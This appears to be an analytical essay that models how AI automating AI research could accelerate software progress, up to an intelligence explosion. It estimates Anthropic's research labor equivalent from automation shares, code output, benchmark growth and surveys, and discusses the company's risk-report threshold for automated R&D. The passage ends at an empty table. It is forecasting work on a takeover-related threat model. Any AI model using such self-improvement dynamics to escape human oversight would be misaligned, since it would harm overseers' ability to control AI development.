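Most forecasters convert research labor into progress with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. For AI, A usually measures software efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Measured by the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

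R is the amount of research labor. A forecaster can enter a parallel equivalent for R because the duplication exponent λ already allows for repeated work. Idea difficulty, β, measures how fast further improvements get harder to find as the technology improves, an effect economists call "fishing out". Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. It cancels out of any comparison between progress with and without AI.

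People usually describe AI progress as a growth rate, such as a tripling every year. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives that rate:

growth rate = δ · R^λ / A^β

If β is 1, a fixed staff adds the same absolute amount every year. Software that improves from 1 to 3 in the first year reaches 5 in the second and 7 in the third, so its growth falls from 200% a year to 67% and then 40%. Ord notes that, in Jones's equation, a constant number of researchers can't sustain even steady exponential growth. A laboratory has to keep adding research labor to keep its software tripling every year.

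### Gains that fade

Suppose a laboratory hires just fast enough to keep its software tripling every year. It then adopts AI that makes its research labor worth 2.7 times as much, which doubles the rate of progress if λ is 0.7. The staff keep growing as before, but the AI doesn't get any better. Progress speeds up at once. The laboratory then reaches the harder improvements sooner, and its growth rate falls back toward the old one. After t years, it is progressing faster than a laboratory that never had AI by a factor of

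1 / (1 − ½ · 3^(−βt))

The table uses the lowest and highest values of β that Kwa considers plausible in METR's note.

| Time since the AI arrived | Multiplier if β = 0.3 | Multiplier if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| 2 years | 1.35 | 1.06 |

The laboratory keeps a permanent lead. If β is 1, its software ends up twice as good as it would have been without AI, a lead of about eight months. If β is 0.3, it ends up ten times as good, a lead of about 25 months. In both cases, the lead is the time the laboratory would have needed to multiply its research labor by 2.7 by hiring at its usual pace.

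A progress multiplier therefore needs a date and a point of comparison. One year after the AI arrives, with β at 1, the laboratory is progressing 1.2 times as fast as one that never had AI. But if it switched its AI off that day, its rate of progress would halve. It would then be slower than the laboratory without AI, despite having the same amount of labor, because the improvements it had left to find would be harder. An observed speed-up over time, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, measures neither the factor of 1.2 nor the factor of 2.

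The gain doesn't fade if the labor equivalent keeps rising. But for software progress to stay twice as fast, research labor has to grow twice as fast, not just be larger by a fixed factor.

### The returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. If one laboratory has twice as much research labor as another at every date, its cumulative effort is also twice as large, and its technology is r doublings ahead. When growth is steady, r also equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research labor. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is about four doublings. Over the same 43 years, chip density doubled about every two years, or about 21 times, so r is about 5.

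Progress in chips didn't explode despite such a high r, because people did the research and their number grew slowly. But if AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of software efficiency then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

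Chan and colleagues calculate how fast such a process could go. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency raises its growth rate by 31%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, software progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

While people still do some of the work, research labor may grow more slowly than software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that for progress to keep accelerating at this stage without more staff or chips, each additional point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, and they see signs that it is rising.

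### What the evidence on r can bear

Chan and colleagues take their values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For each field, Ho and Whitfill compared a published estimate of how fast software efficiency had improved with the number of papers listed for each year in OpenAlex, a database of academic work. The published estimates give only an average growth rate for each field, not yearly figures, which is too little data to estimate λ and β separately. Ho and Whitfill therefore used Bayesian inference, starting with a broad range of plausible values and using the data to narrow it.

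The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its 90% interval, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values on both sides of 1, so they are consistent with either acceleration or slowdown.

Chan and colleagues say that Ho and Whitfill measure labor by counting authors, but Ho and Whitfill themselves describe counting papers, which gives productive researchers more weight. Both methods miss contributions from neighboring fields, such as computer vision's part in the residual connections used in today's language models.

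Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on one company. From the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency tripled. In natural logarithms, those growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Computing power made up about two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight:

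r = 1.1 / (0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85) = 0.96

This is just below the threshold of 1, but it depends heavily on the rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold. One estimate for the initial training of the largest models, 2.5-fold, would lower r from 0.96 to 0.8, while a tenfold rate would raise it to 2.0. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

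These rates may also misstate what researchers contributed. Epoch AI suggests that a large part of the efficiency gains may come from a handful of innovations that work better with more training compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in little ones. If computing power had stayed the same, the same discoveries might have produced much smaller gains, in which case the estimates of r are too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the initial training, and including those would raise r.

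A bigger correction is needed because all the estimates cover years when researchers' computing power for experiments was growing too. If only labor grows, research effort rises by less. Ho and Whitfill judge that r should then be a third as large, which lowers their range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6 and the OpenAI figure to 0.3. At those values, even fully automated research would slow down over time unless the company kept adding chips.

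### Two exponents for labor

That correction assumes that labor and experiment compute each have a fixed exponent, and other forecasters make the same assumption. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses

research effort = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so a laboratory makes progress twice as fast if its people work twice as fast and have twice the experiment compute. Doubling only the labor makes software progress 1.46 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes progress about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgment, and he finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. At those limits, doubling the labor would make progress 1.23 or 1.62 times as fast. He intends the rule for increases of less than about 30-fold, and for the immediate effect, before ideas get harder to find.

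Kwa gives labor much less weight in METR's note. He takes the sum of the two exponents to be between 0.8 and 1, and labor's share of that sum to be between 0.12 and 0.35. A labor exponent of 0.25 fits these ranges, and at that value doubling the labor makes software progress only 1.19 times as fast.

The two rules seem to disagree about how much labor matters because they define labor differently. In Greenblatt's rule, labor is a serial equivalent (faster researchers), while in Kwa's, L/(1 − f) is a parallel equivalent (more researchers). To compare the rules, a forecaster has to use λ to convert Kwa's doubled staff into a gain in speed before applying Greenblatt's exponent.

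| Duplication exponent (λ) | Gain in speed that matches twice the staff | Software progress under Greenblatt's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.32 times | 1.16 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 1.31 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1.46 times |

At a λ of about 0.45, near the low end of the values forecasters use, Greenblatt's rule gives 1.19, the same as applying an exponent of 0.25 directly to the staff. At a λ of 0.7, a real disagreement remains, but it is between 1.31 and 1.19 rather than between 1.46 and 1.19.

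The right exponent depends on the kind of equivalent. If a survey asks staff how many extra colleagues their AI is worth, raising the answer to the power of 0.55 overstates the effect on progress. Kwa's exponent already includes the loss from duplicated work, so applying λ as well would count it twice. In his later post on Anthropic, Kwa estimates a serial equivalent and so uses Greenblatt's rule. Under that rule, doubling the speed of research takes a serial equivalent of about 3.5.

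Growth in experiment compute matters a great deal under either rule. Kwa notes that companies' compute is tripling every year. With an exponent of 0.45, that multiplies research effort by 1.6 a year, more than a laboratory gains from doubling the speed of its staff once. He also works through a case in which compute grows eightfold over two years while the serial equivalent reaches 3.5. Compute then multiplies research effort by 2.55 and AI labor multiplies it by 2, for a total increase of 5.1 times.

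Kwa says this makes progress 5.1 times faster, but that leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If software has become nine times as efficient by then and β is 0.5, improvements are three times as hard to find, so the growth rate is 5.1 / 3 = 1.7 times the old one. Only the factor of 2 belongs in a progress multiplier for AI, because the computing power would have grown anyway.

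Some models leave out labor. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of AI's time horizon. On that assumption, automating research tasks would not change the rate of progress, however large the labor equivalent.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Fixed exponents imply an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and experiment compute, so enough labor can always make up for a shortage of compute. This elasticity is separate from the one between research tasks, which determines the size of the labor equivalent. Researchers can save compute by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, but they may still have to test an idea at close to full scale before the company relies on it.

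Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* includes a calculation for a slightly lower elasticity, 0.83, at which unlimited labor would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. The table compares that case with others, all of which assume that experiment compute is fixed and that the two inputs have equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity between labor and compute | 2 times the labor | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
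|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

The last three rows are almost the same for a laboratory whose AI doubles its labor. The elasticity starts to matter when AI multiplies labor tenfold or more, unless the elasticity is close to 0, in which case extra labor achieves nothing even now.

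The first and last rows correspond to the two results in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measure the elasticity by how much a company increases its chips per employee when computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily a company can replace people with chips, the larger the increase.

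In the first specification, the inputs are people and raw computing power. When computing power became 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee, an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

The second specification replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that researchers can't substitute for such experiments at all.

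The results differ because the price of computing power and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions. If computing power halves in price while the largest training runs use ten times as much of it, an experiment at a tenth of full scale costs five times as much as before. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. If the relevant price is that of raw computing power, they spent a larger share on it as it got cheaper, as they would with a substitute for labor. If the relevant price is that of a large experiment, they kept paying as it rose, presumably because they couldn't do without such experiments.

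Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second result most, because it keeps the number of large experiments a company can run the same every year, and that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to estimate. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

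The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. That would make the ratio nine instead of one third. The error wouldn't matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw computing power were the right input, as in the first specification, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate. But the estimate fell from 2.58 to about 0. Both researchers later co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

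Whitfill and Wu also show that once AI can do all the research, the elasticity determines whether software progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. With an elasticity above 1, it can accelerate if λ is greater than β. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the condition is the same except that λ is first multiplied by labor's share of the two exponents, the reduction Ho and Whitfill applied. Below 1, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. There could still be a large temporary speed-up, such as the factor of 30 in Davidson's calculation.

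Experiments on research itself could provide better data. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and counting the improvements each one finds. They also suggest testing how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. If they carry over well, laboratories need fewer large experiments, and the first specification becomes more believable. Only companies with enough chips for the largest training runs could do this second test properly.

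### From software progress to overall progress

A labor equivalent speeds up software progress, but AI also improves because companies train models with more computing power. If s is the share of AI progress that comes from software, and m is the multiplier for software progress, then

overall multiplier = s · m + (1 − s)

Greenblatt has made this calculation twice with different numbers. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels*, published by the end of 2024, he considers AI that is as useful as having employees work three times as fast. With enough compute for experiments, software progress would also be three times as fast. He deducts a quarter of the gain because compute is limited, which leaves software progress 2.5 times as fast. Software accounts for two fifths of progress in this version, so overall progress is 0.4 · 2.5 + 0.6, or 1.6 times as fast. Without the deduction it would be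 1.8 times as fast, and with a deduction of one half, 1.4 times. He also suggests taking the square root of the labor multiplier as a reasonable first guess, which gives a lower result.

In his 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt uses the exponent of 0.55 and attributes two thirds of progress to software. The table applies each version to a serial equivalent of 3.

| Version | Software progress | Software's share | Overall progress |
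|---|---|---|---|
| By 2024, deducting a quarter | 2.5 times | 2/5 | 1.6 times |
| By 2024, square root | 1.73 times | 2/5 | 1.29 times |
| 2026, exponent of 0.55 | 1.83 times | 2/3 | 1.55 times |

The first and last rows give almost the same overall figure only because two changes nearly cancel out. In 2026, Greenblatt expected labor to speed up software progress less, but software to account for a larger share of overall progress. Combining the software multiplier from one version with the share from the other would give an overall figure of 1.33 or 2.0.

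Software's share is hard to determine because it depends on the same uncertain estimates of software progress as r. If training compute triples every year, the share is one half when software efficiency also triples, and about two thirds when software efficiency improves tenfold.

Doubling overall progress is much harder than doubling software progress. If software accounts for two thirds of overall progress, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast to double the total. Under Greenblatt's rule, that takes a serial equivalent of about 5.3. He reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about 8.

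Each step reduces the gain for the laboratory with 100 researchers and half its work automated. If tasks can't replace one another and AI is plentiful, its labor equivalent is 200 researchers, a parallel equivalent of 2. At a λ of 0.7, the serial equivalent is 1.62. With Greenblatt's exponent, software progress is then 1.31 times as fast, and with a software share of two thirds, overall progress is 1.20 times as fast. With Kwa's labor exponent of 0.25, the last two figures would be 1.19 and 1.13.

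All these calculations assume that AI doesn't affect how fast computing power grows. Greenblatt leaves out AI's help with designing chips because hardware research takes longer to produce results. Cunningham and colleagues add another way AI could increase computing power, in which better models bring in more revenue and the company spends it on chips. Those chips would raise the overall multiplier independently of the labor equivalent. A forecaster who measures overall progress at a fast-growing company could easily credit AI researchers with gains that came from chips bought with customer revenue.

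### Waiting for a training run

The equation for progress assumes that an improvement made today helps with tomorrow's work, but many improvements only take effect when a company trains a new model. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and extra researchers can't shorten a run that has already started.

Suppose a company spends three months on research for its next model and three months training it. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the cycle falls from six months to 3.3, so the company produces new models 1.8 times as fast. Even instant research would only double the pace. The company could do more research for the following model while the current one trains, so each new model might be a bigger improvement than the last. But it would have to do that research with its old AI until the new model is ready.

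Ord calls the time one pass through this loop takes the generation time. He shows that if the generation time has a fixed minimum, progress can't approach infinity in a finite time, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. The equation for progress can produce growth that fast only because it allows the generation time to shrink toward zero.

In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times faster within 17 months. From the third doubling of software efficiency onward, each doubling takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. If each doubling required a new training run of today's length, progress would fall behind that schedule within the first year.

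Companies can reduce the delay by improving a finished model with further training or better tools, which takes less time than starting again. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that efficiency gains could also make training runs and experiments progressively shorter. A company that triples its training efficiency could train an equally capable model in one month instead of three, but a better model would take longer than a month. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much these methods can reduce the delay, and Ord expects that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once the generation time can't get any shorter.

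## Do the conversions agree when tried on a real company?

Anthropic is the best documented case for testing the whole chain of conversions. During 2026, outsiders learned how much of its research work AI did, how much code its staff produced and how fast its models improved. A forecaster can estimate the company's labor equivalent from any of these figures, and the estimates should roughly match if the conversions work.

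### From the automated share

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own measurements of how much of its research and development work AI finished while people supervised only in broad terms. The share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. If extra work on one task can't replace work on another, and AI labor is plentiful, then by the formula L/(1 − f), automating 26% of the work is equivalent to having 1.35 times the staff. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, software progress would then be 1.18 times as fast.

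That treats the 1.35 as a gain in speed, which is correct if AI frees about a quarter of every researcher's week and they all finish their own work sooner. If AI instead frees some researchers entirely and they join other people's projects, the 1.35 is a gain in headcount, and at a λ of 0.7 it makes software progress only 1.12 times as fast. The labor equivalent would be higher if tasks could partly substitute for one another, but no more than 1.8 times the staff at a σ of 0.5 and 2.2 times at a σ of 0.61.

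The March figure is hard to believe as a measure of what AI contributed. A share of 1% converts into 1.01 times the staff, which would mean Anthropic could have switched its AI off and lost almost nothing. But according to Kwa, its contributors merged 5.8 times as much code per person in the first quarter as in 2021–2024, and in a company survey that March the median employee reported producing four times as much with AI.

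The explanation is that the share counts only work that AI takes over. Suppose an engineer needs one hour instead of five for a pull request because an agent writes most of it under close direction. AI has saved four hours, but a person still did the task, so it adds nothing to the share. If AI makes people g times as fast at the work they keep, the labor equivalent without substitution becomes

L · g / (1 − f)

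Kwa estimates from code output that the research labor equivalent is 2.5 times the staff. If f is 0.26, people would have to be 1.85 times as fast at their remaining work to reach that figure.

The true figure could still be below 1.35 if some of the 26% is work that nobody would have done by hand, or if supervising the agents takes much of people's time.

Using AI's 80% share of code as f would give an equivalent of five times the staff. But if coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and AI now does 80% of that work, f is 0.4 and the equivalent is 1.67 times the staff. Even 0.4 is probably too high, since people still spend time specifying and checking the code AI writes.

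### From eight times as much code

Anthropic's merged code had increased eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, and Kwa calculates how much more research this implies. He divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and communicating, and assumes AI helps only with coding.

He starts with an elasticity of 1 between the two kinds of work. Research output is then

Y = (code)^β · (other work)^(1−β)

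where β is the share of time that went on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be one half. At this elasticity, people keep dividing their hours in the same way however fast coding becomes, so the amount of other work stays the same. Eight times the code therefore multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or 2.83. This is a serial equivalent.

At other elasticities, people change how they spend their time. Kwa writes g for the speedup on each hour of coding, M for the increase in code and U for the labor equivalent, and derives two equations:

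U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

M is 8, so choosing a value of σ fixes both g and U.

| Elasticity between code and other work (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labor equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

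The labor equivalent hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend less time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much code would then have required an enormous speedup, which would also have freed most of their day for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all day coding, and a much smaller speedup explains the same output.

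This offset occurs because 8 happens to be close to e², or about 7.4, the value of M at which Kwa shows that small changes in σ around 1 have no effect. If code output grew to 20 times its old level, the same equations would give a labor equivalent of 3.4 at a σ of 0.5 and 6.0 at a σ of 2. The method will therefore get less precise if code output keeps growing.

The labor equivalent depends heavily on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa set β to one half because that was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. With an elasticity of 1, the labor equivalent is 1.9 if β is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%.

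Kwa also uses the increase in code to estimate σ. If σ were 0, every extra piece of code would need a matching amount of other work, and staff who had spent half their time on other work could at most have doubled their output of both. He thinks it reasonable that coding is less than 23 times as fast and still takes more than 17% of people's time, which would put σ at 0.5 or higher. That fits the value near 0.5 that Ahmadpoor and Jones found for human collaborators. But this estimate assumes staff divide their time well. Someone confident that σ is close to 0 could conclude instead that most of the new code contributes nothing to research.

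### How much of the new code is worth having

AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code that a large experiment depends on. Kwa divides coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and gives the high-stakes part a smaller speedup, which lowers the labor equivalent to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without, and with AI they added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (range 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83 would reduce it to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code would then give a labor equivalent of 1.84 to 2.08.

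Kwa doubts that longer code accounts for more than a factor of about two. At the end of 2025, AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, and output per person was 2.5 times its old level. With newer models, it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level, and from what he has heard, these models don't write much longer code than the older ones. This is a good argument about the later growth, but it doesn't show how much of the first 2.5-fold increase came from longer code. Kwa also concedes that code may get longer once researchers no longer have time to read it.

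Some of the new code may also be barely useful or written for fun, and some may go into Anthropic's products without speeding up research. But AI also helps with work other than coding. If it made that work only 1.3 times as fast, the labor equivalent would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

After weighing all this, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he notes that others at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, accepts that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single measure. Rush puts the real increase closer to 2.5-fold if AI writes code 1.5 times as long as a person would and about half of the code has very little value. With that increase, Kwa's formula gives a labor equivalent of only 1.6.

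Both of Rush's discounts are within the range of the evidence. Anthropic could measure the first by cutting samples of human-written and AI-written code to the fewest lines that still work and comparing how much is left. The second is harder to measure because someone has to judge what each piece of code was worth.

### From the speed of progress

A forecaster can also start from the rate at which Anthropic's models improve and work back to labor. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's November assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

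METR says that Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most direct evidence on the software multiplier. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

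The published estimate therefore relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

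METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. At that share, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and makes overall progress 1.72 times as fast as in the earlier period. If software accounts for two thirds of progress,

software multiplier = 1 + 0.72 / (2/3) = 2.08

labor equivalent = 2.08^(1/0.55) = 3.8

Converting the ends of the confidence interval in the same way gives labor equivalents of 2.4 and 8.1, and converting the figure for all developers gives 2.0. In April, Redwood Research called a serial equivalent of 4 at Anthropic very unlikely.

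All these numbers assume that a rise in the index reflects better software, but a model's score also rises when a company trains it with more computing power. An unusually large training run during the past year would have raised the growth rate without any contribution from research labor, and the gain would not repeat unless the next run was unusually large too. METR, which saw the training data, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this.

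The conversion also depends on how much of the index's rise came from software rather than from steady growth in training compute. If software accounts for half of progress instead of two thirds, the labor equivalent rises from 3.8 to 5.1. The calculation assumes that a point on the index represents the same proportional improvement at every level, which is doubtful for benchmarks close to their maximum scores. The index covers well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work could have sped up less.

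### Why the equivalent might be ten

Because improvements get harder to find, a labor equivalent of 3.8 is enough to reach the faster pace but not to sustain it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that doubling overall progress requires software progress two to three times as fast. She treats labor and experiment compute as about equally important, so she squares that figure to get four to nine times the labor at the start. After several months at the new pace, she thinks the labor needed may be about ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about 12 times.

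The equation for progress gives a similar result. Suppose Anthropic's software would have become three times as good in a year at the old pace, but improved 2.08 times as fast instead. After that year, it would be 3.3 times as good as it would have been at the old pace. At a β of 0.5, further improvements would be 1.8 times as hard to find, and keeping up the faster pace would take a labor equivalent of 11. At a β of 0.3, it would take 7.

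These larger numbers would be hard to reconcile with Kwa's. A labor equivalent of 10 in October would require research labor to have grown fourfold in the few months after the spring quarter he studied. The larger numbers also depend on the assumption that labor was the only input to grow faster than before.

### Who bought the extra experiments?

Experiment compute may have grown faster too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI gives a company a strong reason to buy more of it. Researchers who produce twice as many ideas need to test twice as many, so a sensible company expands its research compute in step with its labor. If both grow by a factor K beyond their old trends, Greenblatt's rule gives

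K^0.55 · K^0.45 = K

A software multiplier of 2.08 then requires a labor equivalent of only 2.08, rather than 3.8.

Tadepalli's post assigns less than half of the acceleration to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI system, gives the division as 44% to AI, 36% to research compute and 20% unexplained. It also lists the assumptions on which the result depends:

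- Research compute has a constant cost. If Anthropic has to take chips from customers or from training, each further chip costs it more, and it will buy fewer. AI's share gets back to 80% only if that cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute.
- Anthropic adjusted quickly. For AI to deserve 80%, the company would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.
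- Labor doesn't dominate research. An exponent of 0.9 for labor would rescue METR's figure, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute.

Anthropic has not published how much its research compute has grown, so Tadepalli infers the growth from what a well-run company would do. The interviews give this some support, as one researcher told METR that people there are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." Anthropic could also afford the chips, because its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* That growth might have led Anthropic to expand research compute even if AI had made nobody more productive.

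METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because the 80% figure may include the effect of extra research compute that Anthropic bought only because AI made it useful. If so, 80% is the share of the acceleration that Anthropic would lose if it had no AI and cut its research compute to match. A research labor equivalent holds experiment compute fixed, so it should exclude the effect of that extra compute. Tadepalli's method is therefore better for calculating one, provided that research compute grew in step with labor.

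### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's published claims are about the pace of progress. In April, the company said that acceleration from AI fell "well short" of doubling that pace. Kwa considers this consistent with his own estimate, because 2.83 times the labor makes research and development only 1.77 times as fast under the same exponent of 0.55.

By August, Anthropic was less certain in private than in public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded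 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a factor of 2, so a small difference here had consequences. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the warning threshold. Cotra notes that in early November Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

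The labor equivalent implied by that factor depends on what the factor measures. If 1.97 is a multiplier for overall progress, as in the policy, the labor equivalent is about 5.1. If it measures the speed of software progress, the labor equivalent is 3.4, and if it measures how fast researchers work, the labor equivalent is also 1.97.

### A randomized test and a survey

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure researchers' gains. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which further trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

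The fixed task keeps people from switching to jobs that AI does well, and comparing two models means no one has to work without AI. But this comparison doesn't measure the gain over using no AI, which is needed to calculate a labor equivalent.

Kwa's method can supply the missing step. In the last quarter of 2025, when he thinks Anthropic had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, its code output was 2.5 times the old level, which gives a labor equivalent of about 1.6. Multiplying by 1.8 gives 2.8, almost exactly what he gets from the eightfold increase two quarters later. The match is partly luck. In his model at an elasticity of 1, coding became 3.2 times as fast between those quarters, and AI did not speed up other work. Speeding up a script is mostly coding, but the participants gained much less than that. Either the task required more thought than typical coding, or some of the extra code at Anthropic was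 worth little.

Surveys cover more kinds of work but rely on people's guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced because of AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. When METR asked how much faster they did their tasks, the median was 3 times. Asked the same question about different dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

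Few of the respondents' answers can be checked. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could see public work for only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know how badly developers misjudged AI's effect in its 2025 experiment, gave the lowest answers of any group.

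The survey also suggests that people don't easily separate number from speed. METR expected the parallel estimates to be higher than the serial ones, but the answers showed no clear difference, so a company that surveys its staff should be careful about treating an answer as a parallel rather than a serial equivalent.

Still, the gap between speed and value helps in interpreting Anthropic's own surveys, because METR suspects that staff report their speed on the tasks they now do rather than the value of their work. If they overstate value by the same proportion as METR's respondents, the fourfold gain they reported in March becomes 1.9 to 2.7 times, and the informal reports of 12 times become 5.6 to 8 times.

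### How far the estimates agree

The table compares the main estimates. All its figures are based on Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and the assumptions that every labor equivalent is serial and that software accounts for two thirds of progress.

| Starting point | Labor equivalent | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
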